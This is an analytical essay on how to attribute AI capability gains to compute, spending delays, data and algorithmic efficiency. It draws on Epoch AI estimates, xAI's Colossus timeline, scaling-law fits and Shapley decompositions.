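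Laboratories train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict huge amounts of text, and in post-training, developers refine it, increasingly through reinforcement learning. Until 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. The techniques behind reasoning models made extra post-training much more valuable. In an illustration by Epoch AI, a model costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training would give about the same performance. This tenfold saving in pre-training is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies between benchmarks.

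OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI chose a smaller one because post-training at that size would have needed more experiments and data than it had time for. Competition added to the time pressure. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

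The money identity gives a minimum size for this shift. Spending on research compute rose 1.8x, and if FLOP per dollar rose 1.49x, the same share of the budget would have bought a run about 2.7x the size of GPT-4.5's. GPT-5's run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's, so the share spent on the flagship model's final run probably fell by a factor of at least 2.7.

The explanation for the improvement from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 therefore depends on which compute one counts. Training compute fell, so an analyst who looks only at final runs has to credit better methods with more than all of the gain. An analyst who looks at research compute sees that spending nearly doubled, and could reasonably argue that the extra money paid for the experiments behind those methods. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* uses total research compute and assumes for simplicity that experiments and final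 runs grow in proportion to it, which was clearly not the case for GPT-5.

Like GPT-5, most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than 3x GPT-4's training compute. At 5x a year, the largest runs would have grown about 56x over that period. The gap arose because the largest runs did not always produce the best models. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, used more than 3x GPT-4's compute without clearly beating its best rivals. The ECI follows the best models, so the training compute behind its records grew much more slowly than the headline trend. Since the index was speeding up at the time, larger final runs are an unlikely cause of the acceleration.

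Epoch AI expected the reduction in training compute to be temporary. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing 10x every four months. If it started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training in eight months, and each further increase would make the whole run substantially larger. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

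### Compute that the usual counts miss

Reinforcement learning makes training compute harder to measure. The model must generate many attempts at each problem to learn from, and generating text uses chips less efficiently than pre-training does. Denain and Wu assume utilization of 15% to 35% for pre-training and 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, though their appendix gives 1% to 10% for the latter. At the midpoints of these ranges, a dollar spent on reinforcement learning buys about a fifth to a half as many FLOP as a dollar spent on pre-training. A laboratory that moves money from pre-training to reinforcement learning will therefore appear to have cut its training compute, even if it spends the same amount on the final run.

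Synthetic data, which is training material that a model writes, raises much the same difficulty as distillation when a large model writes the data for a small one. It isn't clear whether the small model's training compute should include any of the large one's. Denain and Wu count generating synthetic data as research, outside the final run. GPT-5's total could be quite different under another rule.

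When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI has estimated some language models' training compute from their benchmark scores. This is a sensible way to guess which models are large, but using those estimates to explain why models score well would be circular.

The 5x trend is poorly supported for the most recent period. Epoch AI noted in May 2026 that it had limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a documented estimate of training compute for a closed frontier model released in 2026. Epoch AI's prediction about GPT-6 therefore remains untested, even though OpenAI has released GPT-6 Astra.

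## The delay between spending and new models

The models released in any year depend mostly on money that laboratories committed earlier. Anyone who credits the 2024 acceleration to spending therefore has to show that the money was committed early enough to affect the models released that year.

### From commitment to release

Spending begins as a commitment, such as a data centre lease or an order for chips. If the data centre doesn't exist yet, construction is usually the longest stage. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to one gigawatt of capacity, and Epoch AI now puts the typical time at 2.1 years. Electricity can add to the wait, because the largest American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build. OpenAI's Stargate Abilene site in Texas is expected to take about two years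 and cost $32 billion, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. The site shortens the wait for power by burning natural gas on site at first and drawing on the grid later.

Construction dates are inexact. Epoch AI estimates them from satellite images, permits and company statements, and by default it assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation. Large sites also open in phases. In late 2025, Epoch AI expected Microsoft's Fairwater site to open its first phase in March 2026 and to be fully running in September 2027, so money from a single announcement could reach models a year and a half apart.

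Chips take roughly half a year to buy and receive. Meta's order of 10,000 Nvidia A100s took six months, and analysts reported waits of tens of weeks for the newer H100, according to Epoch AI.

Laboratories also run experiments before starting a large training run. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of notes on a recorded discussion among OpenAI staff, quotes one of them as saying that work on the model began about a year before the run. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes a remark from the same discussion about "a number of very large de-risking runs", meaning trial runs to find problems early.

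The main training run then takes about three months. Epoch AI lists 95 days for GPT-4, 100 for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and 89 for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. It estimates that training times at the frontier have grown about 1.4x a year since 2020. That is well below the 2.1x a year that the hardware identity leaves for longer runs, so part of the 2.1x probably has another source. Epoch AI thinks runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer would do better to wait for improved chips and methods.

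It is harder to tell how long post-training and testing each take. Epoch AI notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and a model's announcement.

Some of these stages overlap. Experiments can run on older chips while builders finish the new site, so adding up every duration would overstate the delay.

### Larger budgets and longer waits

How long a laboratory waits depends heavily on how much compute it wants. The first three columns below come from Epoch AI. The last adds five months, as a rough allowance for training, post-training and testing:

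| What the laboratory needs | Spending on compute | Lead time | Time to a released model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About 0 | About 5 months |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 years | About 11 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years | 1.4 to 2.4 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years | 2.4 to 3.4 years |
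| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years | 2.4 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years | 4.4 to 5.4 years |

Epoch AI defines lead time as ending when a model is deployed. But a laboratory that rents chips still needs months to train a model on them, so Epoch AI's estimates look more like the time spent waiting for compute. That is why the table has an extra column.

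Larger increases in compute take longer because each step up in scale depends on a slower supplier. Google Cloud takes reservations for chips between six hours and three days ahead. Chip factories buy most of their advanced equipment from the Dutch company ASML, which needs 12 to 18 months to deliver it. In one essay, Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time, but it later mentions eight months and says the figure could be as low as four.

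If the delay lengthens as budgets grow, growth in compute can slow even when growth in spending commitments doesn't. Suppose a laboratory's commitments grow tenfold in two years, or about 3.2x a year, while its delay grows from one year to two. Money committed at the start reaches models at the end of year one, and money committed two years later reaches them at the end of year four. The tenfold increase therefore takes three years to reach models, and the compute behind them grows only about 2.2x a year. Epoch AI estimated that longer lead times would delay a trillion-dollar cluster at OpenAI from around 2030 to around 2035.

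No single delay therefore fits the whole record. A delay of five months is about right for a model trained on rented chips, but assuming five months for a model that needed a new gigawatt site would date the spending about two years too late.

The delay applies only to new compute. A laboratory that moves chips it already has from experiments to a final training run can get a larger model within months, and a chart of total spending would not show the change.

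### Colossus and the Grok models

Elon Musk's company xAI offers an unusually well-dated case. It trains its Grok language models at Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. The main dates are:

| Date | Event | Days since construction began |
|---|---|---|
| Early May 2024 | xAI breaks ground | 0 |
| Start of September 2024 | Colossus opens with 100,000 H100s | 122 |
| Early January 2025 | Pre-training of Grok 3 ends | About 250 |
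| February 2025 | Colossus reaches 200,000 chips | 276 |
| 17 February 2025 | xAI releases Grok 3 | About 290 |
| July 2025 | xAI releases Grok 4 | About 430 |

The construction dates come from xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*, and Fortune (2024) reported the opening. xAI had expected to need 24 months, based on others' advice. It was probably faster partly because it moved into an abandoned Electrolux factory, as Junge notes in *Some Grok 3 Launch Highlights*. NVIDIA says that training began 19 days after the first rack of chips arrived.

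Grok 3 therefore came out about nine and a half months after construction began. Building took four months, pre-training ended four months after that, and the release followed about six weeks later. Epoch AI lists 90 days of training, so roughly a month between the end of construction and the end of pre-training went on something else, perhaps getting the new cluster to run reliably. Musk said that pre-training used ten times the compute of Grok 2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*. SiliconANGLE (2024) reports that Grok 2 had trained on 15,000 chips. It also reports that xAI hoped to release Grok 3 by the end of 2024, so even this fast project ran several weeks late.

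The delay may have been longer than nine and a half months, because spending could have begun before May. SiliconANGLE reports that Tesla, Musk's car company, may have originally planned to use some of the chips. If so, someone committed the money for them before xAI broke ground.

The project also shows why one investment can have several delays. Colossus reached its full 200,000 chips in the month Grok 3 came out, too late to help with that model's pre-training. The added chips were available for Grok 4, which came out about 14 months after construction began. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million to train. xAI spent most of the construction money in 2024, while the resulting models came out over the following year.

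OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took much longer. In the discussion that Deciphr AI summarised, held shortly after the model's release in February 2025, a staff member said the project had started "basically two years ago or so" in anticipation of a big new cluster. According to Lockwood's notes, no single cluster had enough compute, so OpenAI had to train across more than one. An analyst who applied xAI's delay to OpenAI would place the start of the GPT-4.5 project more than a year too late.

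### Shifting one curve to meet another

A lag test uses these delays to look for a link between spending and capability. The analyst finds the dates at which each series bends, moves the spending series later by the expected delay, and checks whether the bends line up. In a more general version, the analyst fits

growth in capability at time t = a + b × growth in spending at time t − L

where L is the delay, and a and b are fitted numbers. A good fit with b above zero counts as evidence that spending drove capability.

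The test can't use a series that grows at a constant rate, because every delay would fit it equally well. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's compute spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and puts the growth at 4x a year. If spending grew at exactly that rate, shifting the curve six months later would be the same as halving every value on it, and the growth rate would not change. Only changes in the growth rate can distinguish one delay from another.

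There are few bends in spending to choose from, and the best candidate is the 2023 surge in chip sales. If the bend came during that year, it preceded the April 2024 break in the ECI by 4 to 15 months. That delay is plausible for a laboratory that buys its own chips and installs them in an existing building.

The match is much less impressive once uncertainty is taken into account. Epoch AI's interval for the date of the break runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the lead times in the table range from 5 months for rented chips to 29 months for a new data centre, so a spending bend at any time between October 2020 and March 2024 would fit. So would a bend in almost anything else during those three and a half years, even something unrelated to AI.

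The choice of spending series further widens the range of possible delays. Announcements can come years before a model, a cloud company's capital spending perhaps a year or two before, and a laboratory's rental bill only months before. An analyst who can pick both the series and the delay will nearly always find a combination that fits.

A second change in trend gives a stricter test, because the same delay has to fit both. Growth in chip sales slowed sharply in 2024. If the delay was again 4 to 15 months, progress should have slowed at some point between May 2024 and April 2025. Instead, Epoch AI finds that the record ECI score has risen at a steady rate since September 2024.

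Someone who thinks the surge mattered could reply that models depend on the total stock of chips, which grows more steadily than new sales, or that worldwide sales are a poor guide to how many chips the leading laboratories had. Both replies are reasonable, but they also weaken the match between the surge and the April 2024 break, because that match relied on the same sales figures.

### When progress brings in the money

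Even a precise match in dates would not rule out reverse causation, in which new models lead to spending. The 2023 surge in chip sales, for example, was partly a response to ChatGPT and GPT-4.

In AI, spending and model capability probably influence each other. Epoch AI expects investors to pay for compute in stages, see what the resulting models earn, and then decide whether to pay for more. A capable model in one year leads to spending the next year and, after a further delay, to another model. An analyst can therefore find that spending comes before capability or after it, depending on which of these steps they look at. If the 2023 surge did help to cause the 2024 break, some of the credit belongs to the earlier models that set off the surge.

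Anticipation is harder to deal with, because it can make spending come before a gain in capability that the spending didn't cause. Suppose a laboratory discovers in January that a new training method works, and orders more chips in February because it expects to need them. In September it releases a much better model, trained with the new method on its old chips. The public record shows a large order followed seven months later by a jump in capability, although the order contributed nothing to the jump. Economists often study timing with the Granger test, which checks whether past spending improves a forecast that already uses past capability. The test could well give a positive result here, because the order is an early sign of what the laboratory already knows.

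OpenAI, for example, planned GPT-4.5 around a cluster that it knew was coming when it started work on the model. The company presumably paid for the chips because it expected to train a worthwhile model on them.

Timing is better for ruling causes out than for confirming them. Colossus opened in September 2024, about five months after Epoch AI's best estimate for the break in the ECI, so its chips can't explain a speed-up that had already begun. The cluster could have contributed only indirectly, because a laboratory that expects a new cluster may use its existing compute more freely.

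Some models leave out the delay. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker tie growth in the time horizon to growth in OpenAI's research compute. For simplicity, they assume a change in compute affects capability immediately, though they acknowledge there must be some delay, if only for training. The omission doesn't matter as long as compute grows steadily, because a delay then leaves the growth rate unchanged, which is also why a lag test can't use a steady series.

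Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's assumption of no delay matters once compute growth changes, as it does in their forecasts of a slowdown. If compute growth halves and the effect takes a year to arrive, the time horizon keeps growing at its old pace for that year, and every later milestone comes a year sooner than the model predicts. This error is fairly small next to the delays they forecast, such as a one-month time horizon arriving in 2033 instead of 2029. The assumption would be a serious problem for explaining the 2024 acceleration, because without a delay, compute can account for it only if compute growth rose at the same moment as capability growth. They don't attempt this explanation, since they treat both growth rates as constant from 2019 to 2025.

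## Measuring algorithmic progress as what compute leaves unexplained

Analysts can't count algorithmic improvements the way they count chips and dollars, so they estimate algorithmic progress indirectly. They measure how much capability has grown, work out how much of that growth the extra training compute would have produced on its own, and credit the rest, called the residual, to algorithms. Any mistake in the compute figures, the capability scores or the assumed link between them ends up in the residual, where it looks like faster or slower algorithmic progress.

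### Tracking the least compute for a fixed score

The simplest method is to pick a test score and track the least training compute any model has needed to reach it. Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition in 2020. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, they rebuilt 15 open-source models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier from 2012, had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months.

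For a chosen score, the analyst fits a straight line to the record lows:

log₁₀ F(t) = a − g × t

Here F(t) is the least training compute that had been enough to reach the score by date t (measured in years), and a and g are fitted constants. The required compute falls by a factor of 10ᵍ each year, so g = 1 means a tenfold fall each year.

Aaron Scher applied this method to language models in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, works on the risks of advanced AI. He combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with an index from the company Artificial Analysis that averages ten benchmarks, and fitted a separate line for every fifth point on the index. Half of his 12 results show how much they vary:

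| Index score to reach | Record-setting models | Dates of first and last | Fall in required compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | March 2023 to August 2025 | 16x |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 9x |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210x |
| 40 | 6 | January to September 2025 | 17x |
| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000x |
| 50 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 2x |

The median of the 12 is 16x a year. Scher's average, weighted by his own judgement, is 57x, which he rounds to 60x in his title. That average depends heavily on the score of 45, where the fitted line fell about 300-fold in under seven months, a pace of 30,000x a year. Without that score, the average is about 25x.

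A reader objected that xAI's Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, two models that used a lot of compute for their ability, were driving the result. Scher reran the analysis without them, and the average fell to 44x while the median stayed at 16x. He accepted a related weakness, that the data leave out closed models whose training compute nobody can estimate well. One is OpenAI's o1, which reached Grok 3's level first and plausibly used less compute. Including it would lower the starting point of the trend line for that level and make the fall less steep.

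Ho and colleagues tried the same method on their own capability scale, sorting models into bands 0.3 units wide, which is about half a year of progress at the frontier. Their estimates ranged from 2x to 400x a year, with a median of about 10x. They also give an example of how the method can break down. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute, and a fivefold fall every month would compound to more than 200 million-fold in a year.

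### Fitting a scaling law with a time trend

A fixed score uses only the few models that set record lows. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), used far more of the available data by fitting one equation to all the models at once. They started from a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

L = E + A / Nᵅ + B / Dᵝ

L is the model's loss, N is its number of parameters (adjustable values), and D is the amount of text it trains on. E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model trained on unlimited text. A, B, α and β are constants. Their preferred version sets E to zero because the data were too weak to estimate it.

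They then supposed that better methods make a model behave as if it were larger and had trained on more text, and that this bonus grows at a steady rate:

effective N = N × e^(p × t)

effective D = D × e^(q × t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so effective compute grows by a factor of e^(p + q) a year even if N and D stay the same. The estimates of p and q are the values that best predict the losses of models of different sizes and dates.

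The data covered about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and their losses on three standard collections of text. The team compared around 90 variants of the equation by how well each predicted models left out of the fit. In the preferred variant, required compute halved every 6.1 months, or 3.9x a year. Taking the other variants into account, their headline estimate is a halving about every 8 months, or about 3x a year, with an interval of 2 to 22 months (64x to 1.5x a year). Compounded from 2014 to 2023, the headline rate implies a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms, but they note that no models in their data show a gain of even 10,000-fold.

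They divided the improvement between compute and algorithms using a Shapley decomposition, which averages each cause's contribution over every order in which the causes can be counted. In the earlier example, where compute grew 5x and efficiency 3x, compute adds 4 units when counted first and 12 when counted last. Its Shapley value is the average, 8 of the 14 units, or 57%. For real pairs of models, compute accounts by this method for 60% to 95% of the gains in predicting text, and algorithms for the other 5% to 40%.

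The equation assumes one constant rate of algorithmic progress, so it is poorly suited to explaining a change of pace. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tested for a change by fitting separate rates before and after the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. The estimated rate was higher after every cutoff, but only the 2017 difference was large, and they warn that the test could easily miss a modest speed-up. Their data also stop before the 2024 acceleration.

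### Regressing capability on compute and date

Ho and colleagues replaced loss with their capability score and fitted

C = a + k × ln F + b × t

where C is the score, F is training compute, t is the release date in years and a is a constant. The number k is the gain from multiplying compute by e (about 2.7), and b is the gain each year at fixed compute. A model released one year later can reach the same score with e^(b / k) times less compute. The fit gave b = 0.37 and a fall in required compute of about 20x a year, with a 95% interval of 7x to 40x.

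This regression has trouble separating the effects of compute and algorithms because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods. When Ho and colleagues left out the date and estimated k from compute alone, k was 0.22, compared with about 0.12 when the date was included. The larger k attributes less of the improvement to algorithms, and the estimated rate of algorithmic progress at the frontier drops to 2.7x a year. Most of the difference between 2.7x and 20x comes from how the improvement is divided between compute and algorithms.

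Their preferred method avoids some of this by estimating k within families of models. Meta trained each generation of its Llama models in several sizes with the same algorithms and data, so differences in score within a generation should come from compute. The average k over three generations was 0.168. Using that k for every other model, they found that b, the quality of a model's methods in their earlier formula, rose by 0.297 a year at the frontier. Required compute therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year.

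The estimated rate of algorithmic progress is very sensitive to k because k is in an exponent. The Llama 2 family alone has a k of 0.20, which gives progress of 4x a year, while Llama 3.1 has a k of 0.12, which gives 20x. The researchers don't know why Llama 3.1 differs, and they are more suspicious of its estimate.

### Why the estimates run from 3x to 20x

The main estimates are:

| Source | Method | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
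|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Scaling law with a time trend | About 3x | 1.5x to 64x (90% interval) |
| Ho and colleagues | Capability score, with k from model families | 6x | 1x to 50x across the families |
| Ho and colleagues | Least compute for a fixed score | 10x | 2x to 400x across score bands |
| Ho and colleagues | Regression on compute and date | 20x | 7x to 40x (95% interval) |
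| Scher | Judgement, after tracking fixed scores | 20x | 2x to 200x (80% interval) |
| Epoch AI's essay on software progress | Judgement on all the evidence | 10x | 2x to 50x (80% interval) |

The essay is by Anson Ho, the first author of both papers by Ho and colleagues. He takes the agreement between different methods as evidence that required compute falls several-fold a year, but he calls the evidence shoddy and says his figure could change from one day to the next.

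The estimates differ partly because the studies cover different things. The 3x figure is based on loss and covers only pre-training. The higher figures are based on benchmark scores from more recent models, so they reflect some of the gains from post-training, including reasoning. None of the studies measures post-training well, because laboratories publish too little about the compute it takes.

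Estimates of algorithmic progress rise from 3x a year in data up to 2023 to 10x or more in later data, but the metric and the coverage also changed, so the comparison can't settle whether progress sped up. Anson Ho thinks the pace may have risen in recent years. If faster efficiency growth alone had caused the 2024 speed-up, it would have had to rise from about 3x to about 45x a year, and the ranges in five of the table's six rows include both numbers.

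More data of the same kind would not solve every problem, because laboratories consider how good their algorithms are when they choose how much compute to use. This creates a selection bias that affects every row based on a fit to past models.

### Which score, and which question

Even with good data, the share of progress credited to algorithms depends on which score is used as the target. According to Epoch AI, an easy score makes algorithms look unimportant, because more compute alone would soon have brought early models up to it. With a hard score, algorithms seem to explain almost everything, because the old methods might have needed an enormous amount of compute to reach it.

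*Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, a 2024 post by Anson Ho, notes that in image recognition the estimated halving time can differ tenfold depending on the score chosen. The choice of metric can also change the result. Language models' losses fell fairly steadily, while the length of text they could handle grew slowly until about 2022 and then rose sharply, so an analyst tracking only loss would have missed the acceleration in text length.

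The post also separates two questions that people often treat as one. The first is how much less compute new methods need to match an old model, and the second is how much more compute the old methods would need to match a new one. Suppose an old method and a new one both score 50 points at 10²² FLOP, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points with the old method and 15 with the new one. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the old method scores 70 and the new one 80. The new method can reach 70 with 4.6 times less compute, but the old method needs ten times more compute to reach 80. The two answers agree only if both methods gain equally from extra compute, and for some methods the gain grows with scale.

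The question about old methods is much harder to answer, because hardly anyone trains an outdated design at today's scale. Scher therefore separates catch-up progress (how fast others can match an existing model with less compute) from frontier progress (how much better methods add to the best models). He estimates catch-up, which may be faster than frontier progress because developers can train on the outputs of the model they are chasing and already know that the result is possible. Estimates of catch-up help predict how soon a capability will spread to smaller developers, but they may be a poor guide to what drove the ECI's record scores.

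Researchers can also hold compute fixed and measure how much the score rises. Ho and colleagues found a median gain of about 0.4 units a year, with results from 0.1 to 1.6. At their average k of 0.168, a gain of 0.4 is equivalent to using about 11 times more compute, close to their median for fixed scores.

### What the residual contains

The counterpart in growth accounting is the Solow residual, which is the growth of output minus the growth of capital and of labour, each weighted by its share of national income. It includes the effects of technology and any other influences on output that were not measured.

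The AI version is weaker in that analysts have to estimate k, its equivalent of the income shares, from the same small set of models as the residual. Economists take the income shares from a country's national accounts, so their weights come from outside the calculation. Economists have also shrunk their residual over the years by measuring inputs they had left out, such as schooling. In AI, the obvious inputs to add are data, research staff and the compute used for experiments.

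Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who says he has no experience of training language models, objects to the label itself. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he argues that "algorithmic progress" covers at least five unlike things:

| Kind of change | Examples | Byrnes's view of its size |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | The network's design and training procedure | A big gain from the transformer, the standard design since about 2018, then probably under 10x in total |
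| Longer inputs | Ways to fit long documents into a chip's memory | Probably very important, but he can't put a number on it |
| Optimisation for particular hardware | Code that keeps chips busy | Perhaps 3x to 20x on a fixed set-up, with a ceiling |
| Data | Expert-written examples, filtering, distillation | Important, size unknown |
| New kinds of ability | Learning from human ratings, reasoning, images, tools | Not measurable as efficiency |

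A tenfold gain since 2018 is only about 30% a year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that the transformer itself gave a 9.6x gain, which is much more than a year's progress at that rate and nearly two years' progress at their own average rate. Their interval runs from 4.3x to 34.5x.

Byrnes notes that three well-known estimates put the halving time at 8, 7.5 and 6 months. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears, because the 8-month figure is for pre-training, while the 7.5-month figure is for the cost of running a finished model, which he thinks falls mainly because of distillation. The 6-month figure is a guess of about 4x a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

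Byrnes suspects that Amodei's guess counts some compute twice. Suppose a lab runs its chips at 60% of peak speed, then buys more, and utilization drops to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. If its engineers bring utilization back to 60%, they might reasonably report a 1.5x gain from better software. An outsider sees more chips at the same utilization and credits the whole increase to compute. Multiplying the two figures counts the 1.5x twice.

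Byrnes also tries to break down a real gain. Nanochat, a small open-source project by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs about $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold fall might be 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from better learning algorithms, 2.5x from optimisation and 8x from better data. Excluding hardware leaves a factor of 100 over seven years, or 1.9x a year, which is below every central estimate in the earlier table. Data would account for 45% of that factor on a log scale. He didn't check these numbers in detail, so they show only that such a split is plausible.

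The residual can also include gains that appear only on tests. If a laboratory tunes its models to popular benchmarks, their scores rise without the models becoming more capable in general, and the method counts the increase as algorithmic progress. To check for this, Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks that major laboratories report with benchmarks that they don't. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported ones, equivalent to less than three months of progress, and random splits of the benchmarks often gave gaps as large. This is mildly reassuring, but laboratories can also tune models to benchmarks whose scores they don't publish.

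### The case that most of it is data

At 10x a year, methods would have improved about a million-fold between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which was released almost six years later. Epoch AI's essay argues that algorithms alone are unlikely to explain this gain, because the two models' designs don't look that different. One explanation is that some changes matter more at larger scale. Another, which the essay takes from the researcher Beren Millidge, is that most of the improvement came from better data.

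Millidge points out that developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily processed text, much of it written by models and aimed at the tasks the developers care about. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data and related costs, including reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks that models learn from by trial and error. Surge AI, which sells training data, had more than $1 billion in revenue as of August 2025.

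Distillation shows how large the gains from data can be. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of the language model BERT with about 3% of the training compute. This counts as an efficiency gain of more than thirty times because the usual method leaves out the compute that trained BERT. The gain is real for a developer who already has the larger model, but it doesn't explain how anyone first reached that level.

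Capabilities improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute. Better data can explain this more easily than methods whose advantage grows with scale, because such methods need larger runs to show their full benefit.

Anson Ho isn't fully convinced, because studies that try to exclude distilled models still find very fast progress. Ho and colleagues estimate 6x a year without distilled models and about 5x with them, so distillation doesn't seem to inflate their estimate. The test is imperfect, since labs rarely say which models they distilled, and o3 itself may have been partly distilled from GPT-4.5. The 2024 scaling-law study attributed most of its efficiency gains to better use of data rather than of parameters, which fits Millidge's argument. But small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed that result, and the equation can't separate better data from algorithms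 that learn more from the same data.

If data does account for much of the residual, some of the progress that people credit to algorithms is really due to spending. Suppose a laboratory keeps its training run at 10²⁵ FLOP, spends an extra $500 million on problems and solutions written by experts, and ends up with a model that would previously have taken 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Because compute didn't grow, an analyst using this method would record a 3x gain in algorithmic efficiency, even though the whole improvement came from the extra spending on data. The analyst would need the laboratory's data budget to find that spending, because it doesn't appear in capital spending or chip counts.

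### A split measured on people at work

Merali also relies on a residual in his experiment with consultants, data analysts and managers, which attributed 56% of the gains to compute and 44% to algorithms. He calls the residual "effectively the Solow residual of AI production" and says it includes users learning to work with AI as well as better models.

In his calculation, each year of model progress cut the logarithm of task time by 0.083. In a separate regression, each tenfold increase in training compute cut it by 0.0608. Compute grew about 6.2x a year over the period, which is 0.79 of a tenfold increase, so compute accounts for 0.79 × 0.0608 = 0.048 of the annual gain. He attributes the remaining 0.035 to algorithms. These rounded figures give a split of 58% for compute and 42% for algorithms, as in the paper's discussion section.

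The estimate for compute is too imprecise to support either split. Its p-value is about 0.31, meaning that if compute had no effect, chance alone would produce a slope at least this far from zero in about 31% of such experiments. The standard error is 0.0593, almost as large as the estimate. A slope one standard error lower would put compute's share of the improvement at about 1%, and a slope one standard error higher would put it at about 115%, before allowing for the uncertainty in the yearly gain.

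The subtraction has two further problems. First, the regression for the yearly gain includes people who worked without AI, whom Merali treats as if they had a model from November 2022, while the compute regression covers only people with AI. Some of the yearly gain may therefore come from having any model at all, which would inflate the share left for algorithms. Second, the compute regression leaves out the release date. Larger models in the study were generally newer, so the slope for compute probably includes some of the effect of better methods, which would inflate the share for compute. Similarly, k rose to 0.22 when Ho and colleagues left the date out. The study does not show which error is larger.

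## Improvements that grow with compute

Suppose a laboratory gives its model ten times the training compute and the score rises by 5 points. A new training method at the old compute raises the score by 3 points. When the laboratory makes both changes, the score rises by 16:

| Training compute | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 0 | 3 |
| 10x | 5 | 16 |

The method's share of the 16 points depends on whether it is counted before or after compute. It gets 3 points if counted first, which is its effect on the small run, and 11 if counted last, because it takes the large run from 5 points to 16. The Shapley decomposition assigns the method the average of these, 7 points, and assigns compute the other 9.

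The two changes add a total of only 8 points when made separately. The other 8 appear only when the laboratory makes both, so they belong to neither cause alone. The Shapley decomposition splits them equally. This rule is sensible because it treats the causes alike and always accounts for the whole gain, but no experiment could show that 4 points each is the true split. Counterfactual shares overlap here too, since the laboratory would have lost 11 of the 16 points without the method and 13 without the compute.

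Taking logarithms solved the order problem when compute and algorithms multiplied each other, but it doesn't here. On a capability scale of the form C = k log F + b, a method that only raised b would add 3 points at any level of compute. Together with the 5 points from a tenfold increase in compute, the total would be 8. The total was 16, so the method also raised k, from 5 points per tenfold increase in compute to 13.

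The new method's efficiency gain then depends on the size of the run. To match its 3-point gain on the small run, the old method would need 10^(3/5), or about 4, times the compute. To match its 16-point gain on the large run, the old method would need 10^(16/5), or about 1,600, times the small run's compute, which is about 158 times the large run's compute. An improvement whose efficiency gain grows with compute is called scale-dependent.

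### Image recognition from 2012 onwards

Measuring an interaction takes all four scores in the table, which researchers can get in some fields. Koch and colleagues, for example, ran new optimisation software on old computers and old software on new ones. They found that hardware had become about 20 times faster, while algorithms had improved about 9-fold for one class of problem and 50-fold for another.

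Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, describe that work but had to estimate the missing scores for their own subject. They used about a hundred models that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and fitted

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, C is effective compute and D is effective data, both in logs. C rises with the compute used and with the year, and D rises with the number of training images and with the year. The effect of the year stands in for better algorithms. Since the two curves multiply each other, extra compute helps more when a model also has plenty of data.

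With three causes there are six possible orders of counting, and Erdil and Besiroglu averaged over all of them. They started from AlexNet and compared it with later models:

| From AlexNet to | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | None added |
| ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 29% | None added |
| BiT-L | 41% | 47% | 12% |
| ViT-H/14 | 44% | 44% | 12% |

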